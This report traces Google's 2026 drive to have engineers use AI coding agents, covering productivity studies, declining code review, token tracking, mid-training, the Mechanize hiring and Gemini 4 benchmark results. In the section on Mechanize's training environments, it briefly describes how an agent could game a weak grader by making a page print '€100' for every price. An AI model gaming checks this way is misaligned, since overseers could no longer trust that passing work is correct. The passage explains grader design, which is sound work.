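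Because the target was public, developers might have split their work into smaller pull requests. The researchers found little sign of this, as the number of files and commits (saved sets of edits) in each pull request stayed the same. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted about 1.8 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI and changed about 2.2 times as many lines. A rise of only about 9% followed the order. Most of the gain began when each developer started using AI, whereas a response to pressure should have appeared in everyone soon after the announcement.

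Developers' active days also rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. If the extra days account for a proportional part of the 77% increase in output, output per active day rose by about 64% (1.77 / 1.08 ≈ 1.64).

The type of work that increased is less certain. Pull requests for new features grew 2.1-fold and those for bug fixes 2.6-fold, so some of the additional output may have been repairs to faulty AI-written code. The researchers had no bug reports to check this, but developers followed their AI-written pull requests with fixes no more often than with features. The researchers also used a program to sort pull requests by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do. The program may therefore have identified more of the features and fixes in the later months, making both appear to grow faster than they did.

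More code does not necessarily mean more software. In research reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't keep up either. This is consistent with the doubling of pull requests, which come early in the process. A team still has to review and test each change, combine it with others and decide that the result is worth releasing, and downloads then depend on whether users want it.

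Code review may be declining too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with them. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

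Pull requests from people who run whole fleets of agents stood out more, because their review rate had fallen from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers were also leaving fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull requests. Google's review rate can't fall this way because it requires a review of every change, but its reviewers can still read less closely. "Approved by engineers" therefore means that somebody accepted the code, but it is weak evidence of how well they understood it.

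### What tracking is good for

Shopify, which sells software for online shops, had a token leaderboard in 2025 that seems to have worked well. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that he talked to the biggest spenders to find out what they were building, which would have been awkward for anyone who had wasted tokens. The most interesting work often came from people whose cost per token was high, rather than from those who used the most tokens.

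Shopify later renamed the board a "usage dashboard" so that people would stop competing on it. The company also cuts off an employee's access when their spending jumps within a day, and the employee can restore it if the jump was intentional. This has caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's systems. Tracking can also prevent much larger losses. Osmonbekov cites an Axios report that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits.

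At Google, low AI use could mean that a team needs help. For example, the model used to migrate advertising IDs was weak in Dart, so a team that works mainly in Dart might well use AI less, and training its engineers would not fix the model. Google can use the count to decide which teams to ask, but only the engineers can explain the cause. They are more likely to answer honestly if their answers don't affect their performance reviews.

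Usage data can also help Google decide where to send its scarce chips, but it can understate demand. A former employee described the internal tools running into capacity limits. When that happens, requests that engineers give up on add no tokens to the data, so their team appears to need less computing power when it may need more. To find such a team, Google would have to count the requests that its systems delayed or refused.

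## June to December 2026: Reorganisation, access to Claude and Gemini 4

In June 2026 Google reportedly turned its strike team into a formal group for mid-training, the stage between general pretraining and post-training. It had set up the team that spring to improve Gemini's coding. The Information has described the original team as short-term, so Google probably no longer expected a short effort to be enough.

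### How mid-training helps a coding agent

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to success, so a model that never succeeds at a task learns very little from it. Suppose a model gets 16 attempts at each task. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working, the model will solve only 1.6% of the tasks at least once (1 − 0.999<sup>16</sup>). If better mid-training raises that chance to 5%, the model will solve 56% of them at least once (1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>), and it will have far more successes to learn from. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might return to an earlier stage of training to fix a weakness in long coding tasks.

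A mid-training group can supply this foundation by adding records of agents searching a codebase, editing files and running tests. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA got most of their gain from such records. If Google's group was working on the public Gemini, it couldn't simply reuse the trillion tokens behind Gemini for Google (GfG), because Google reportedly can't release models trained on its own code, so it would have needed coding tasks from elsewhere.

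### Departures and a late flagship

Google lost two of its best-known AI researchers in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, announced he was leaving for OpenAI, and two days later John Jumper said he was joining Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of the team at his startup, Character.ai. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on the protein-folding system AlphaFold, also went to Anthropic.

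Axios points out that researchers like these know which ideas are worth pursuing and how to run enormous experiments, and that one departure can prompt others. Jumper had reportedly been working on AI coding in April, so his move may have hurt that effort. Employees told Nolan that aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at being behind, and the chance to own shares in a company about to go public had all contributed to the departures. Google was paying some staff large retention bonuses.

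Meanwhile, Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was late. Google had presented it at the I/O conference in May and promised it for June. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July, and Nolan counts three in all. Two people told Cai that Google had held the model back because internal tests showed it still trailing competitors in areas such as coding. Google said the model was in testing.

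Outside testing had also found a gap. In June, Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on Diamond, a difficult set of programming tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%.

Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on the low priority Google had given coding, and one of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025. Two of Cai's sources add that coding had received less computing power because there was a shortage and Gemini's many project leaders disagreed. These problems predate Sergey Brin's April memo, and a model due in June was probably already in training when he wrote it. The delay is therefore poor evidence of whether compulsory agent use or the strike team was working.

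### Kavukcuoglu takes over

On 5 August Google announced that Demis Hassabis would stop running DeepMind and become its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the two executives reportedly involved in the strike team, took over day-to-day operations and now reports to Sundar Pichai. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's original technical co-leads, left to found a startup.

Kavukcuoglu had already been overseeing model development for more than a year, according to five of Cai's sources, so the change was smaller for Gemini than it looked. But he now had the final say on major decisions at DeepMind, and leaders in Google's cloud division expected his appointment to ease their disputes with the lab over chips. Another source said that Brin was using his influence as co-founder to steer resources towards AI that improves itself, the goal he had set out in April. Google declined to discuss Brin's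 role.

Some teams under the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and Google didn't immediately say what would happen to those teams. If it moves their researchers to Gemini, Brin's instruction to use agents for complex tasks would presumably cover them.

In late August, Barret Zoph announced that he would join Google DeepMind as a vice president of research, after co-founding the startup Thinking Machines Lab and briefly returning to OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026).

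### How the Mechanize talks ended

A day after the change of leadership, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google was negotiating with Mechanize, a San Francisco company that trains AI agents to write software. Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Four people familiar with the talks put the deal at more than $1.5 billion. A price of $1.5 billion would be about $43 million for each of the company's 35 or so employees, and three times the $500 million at which investors had valued the whole company earlier in the year.

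Mechanize makes training environments, each consisting of a prompt, a working codebase and a grader, a program that judges what the agent did. An environment based on the travel page with the wrong prices might contain the instruction "Prices in euros appear as dollars; fix this", a copy of the code and a set of tests.

The grader is the hard part to build. If it checks only one hotel at €100, an agent can pass by making the page print "€100" for everything, and training will reward that trick. A good grader has to test other prices and currencies and check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. Google could build similar tasks from its own logs of failed builds, but those tasks would contain its private code. Tasks from an outside company avoid that problem, which may be part of Mechanize's appeal.

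Google hired some of Mechanize's staff but did not buy the company. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese account of a September report by Business Insider, says that the hiring deal was complete. Co-founder Tamay Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had joined DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers reportedly moved with him. Mechanize was expected to continue under a new chief executive. The article describes the financial terms as public but gives only the $1.5 billion figure from the earlier talks, so the final price is uncertain.

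The new employees were working mainly on mid-training, according to IT之家. The environments they build for reinforcement learning can also supply data for mid-training. A company can run an agent through thousands of environments, keep the attempts that pass, and use those records as mid-training text for the next model. It is not clear from the article whether the recruits joined the former strike team or worked alongside it.

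### Claude for every engineer, with a quota

In September Google let engineers across the company use Claude Opus 5 for internal coding. Access had until then been limited mainly to some DeepMind teams and people who could justify an exception. *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026) cites a Business Insider report based on employees' accounts. A Google spokesperson also confirmed that engineers could use selected models from other companies alongside Gemini for specialised work.

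Engineers use Claude through Antigravity, Google's own coding-agent platform, and quotas limit their use of Claude. In April, the policy for most engineers was to use Google's tools with Google's models. The policy still requires Google's tools but now allows other models for some of the work.

Under this arrangement, engineers who choose Claude still test Antigravity and can report its faults, though Google learns less from them about Gemini's faults. Google can also control which code leaves the company more easily when requests go through one platform than if engineers ran Claude Code on their own. The code may not have to leave Google's servers at all, since Google's cloud business already offers Claude to customers, but this is a guess about how Google set it up.

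Claude isn't necessarily the better choice for work on the monorepo, because Anthropic hasn't trained it on Google's code. Its general ability could matter more for difficult reasoning that depends less on internal libraries. The term "specialised work" allows for this kind of choice but doesn't specify which jobs justify using part of an engineer's quota.

The change also made Brin's instruction to Gemini engineers less clear. He had demanded "internal agents" for complex tasks, and Antigravity is an internal tool, but Claude is not an internal model. An engineer could reasonably argue that an Antigravity agent running on Claude counts, while a manager who wanted her to find Gemini's weaknesses by using it could reasonably disagree.

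### Gemini 4 on coding tests

Google began rolling out Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and built Antigravity into its Gemini app for Mac the same day (Li, 2026, *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS*). Carbon followed on 10 November and Neon on 18 November.

Argon did badly on two tests of coding agents, even against earlier versions of its current competitors. In a ranking published by the developers of the programming language Kotlin, Argon scored below Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had 62.7 points. Argon took an average of 27 minutes per task, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 took 11. The other test, sudo L7, appears in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* and is named after a senior grade of engineer. Its 60 tasks require an agent to navigate unfamiliar systems, choose a design and notice when technically correct code should not be released.

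Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports a much better result for the newest model. Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 are one point apart on its Coding Agent Index, a difference too small to mean much.

| Test | Gemini 4 | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlin ranking | Argon 55.0 | Fable 5.1 73.7, Opus 5.5 75.3 | GPT-6 Astra 70.7 |
| sudo L7 | Argon 16.1% | Fable 5.1 32.2%, Opus 5.5 45.6% | GPT-6 Astra 31.1% |
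| Coding Agent Index | Neon 59, Carbon 55 | Fable 5.2 58, Opus 5.5 58 | – |

Neon is also cheaper to run, at $6.86 per task on the Coding Agent Index, compared with $15.47 for Fable 5.2 and $12.61 for Opus 5.5. Scores on the index depend on both the model and the agent program it runs in, so a better program can raise the same model's score. Neon ran in Antigravity, and the Claude models ran in Claude Code.

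The tests contain different tasks, and an agent can be good at one kind and poor at another, so the table doesn't show a rise from far behind in October to level in November. The only like-for-like comparison within Gemini 4 is between Carbon and Neon, which were scored on the same index. Artificial Analysis gives the difference as three points, which presumably doesn't match the table because the table's scores are rounded.

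The comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra is less certain. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design and law. They ranked Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, and described Neon as an impressive improvement that was "still overrated". *Gemini 4 Neon est le modèle d'IA le plus puissant* ("Gemini 4 Neon is the most powerful AI model"), an article on the French developer site Developpez.com, puts Neon ahead of both GPT-6.2 and Opus 5.5 at coding. Artificial Analysis, however, ranks Neon third on general ability, behind Astra and Fable 5.2.

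Neon does lead on LiveBench 2.0, with 87.4% against 84.9% for each of those two models, according to Faisal (2026), *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*. But that score covers browsing, research, design and other work as well as coding. Faisal also dates the underlying data to 6 November, twelve days before Neon's release, and doesn't explain how that is possible.

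Together, the results make Neon a serious competitor to Fable 5.2 on coding-agent tasks, and probably to Astra as well. They are for the public model, so they don't show how well a version trained on Google's code works inside the monorepo. They also don't show why the model improved, or connect the improvement to the pressure on employees to use AI. Google had said by the start of August that it was already training Gemini 4, so the strike team had time to contribute, but new staff, more computing power or the higher priority for coding could each explain the gain.

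### Google's account in November and the April rules

On 9 November Google introduced a "Knowledge Work" layout for using Antigravity in office work. It keeps the same agent but hides the command line and the history of code changes. Google said in its announcement that it was responding to people using the platform for far more than code. Tens of thousands of Google employees outside software engineering, in fields such as sales, finance and law, used Antigravity every week, according to EconoTimes' *Google Adds a Knowledge Work Layout to Its Antigravity AI App* (2026).

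In February, only a handful of non-technical employees had described being told to use AI, so the new figure is a sign that use outside engineering had become common. It doesn't measure how many of these people had been told to use AI or how heavily they used the tool. Google's earlier count of engineers who use agents didn't measure how heavily they used them either.

On 30 November, Google published *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (Schneider, 2026). In it, Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity and came to Google from the startup Windsurf, discusses how autonomous agents and Gemini 4 are changing everyday programming. The article promotes Google's own product, so it is better evidence of how the company wants engineers to work than of how most of them work.

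It is less clear which of the spring's requirements still applied by December. The Information's account of the Jetski leaderboard and the compulsory training dates from April, and Google's statement that managers could choose whether to assess AI use dates from February. Cai and Nolan describe the August reorganisation in detail but don't mention Google ending or extending any of these requirements.

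The leaderboard is the most likely to have changed, because in April Google was already planning to combine its internal coding tools under Antigravity. If Google did so, a ranking based on Jetski alone would soon have left out much of engineers' AI use, and Google would have had to replace it or let it lapse. The reviews didn't depend on any one tool, so a manager who counted AI use in the spring could also count use of Antigravity, and would have to decide whether to count work done with Claude.
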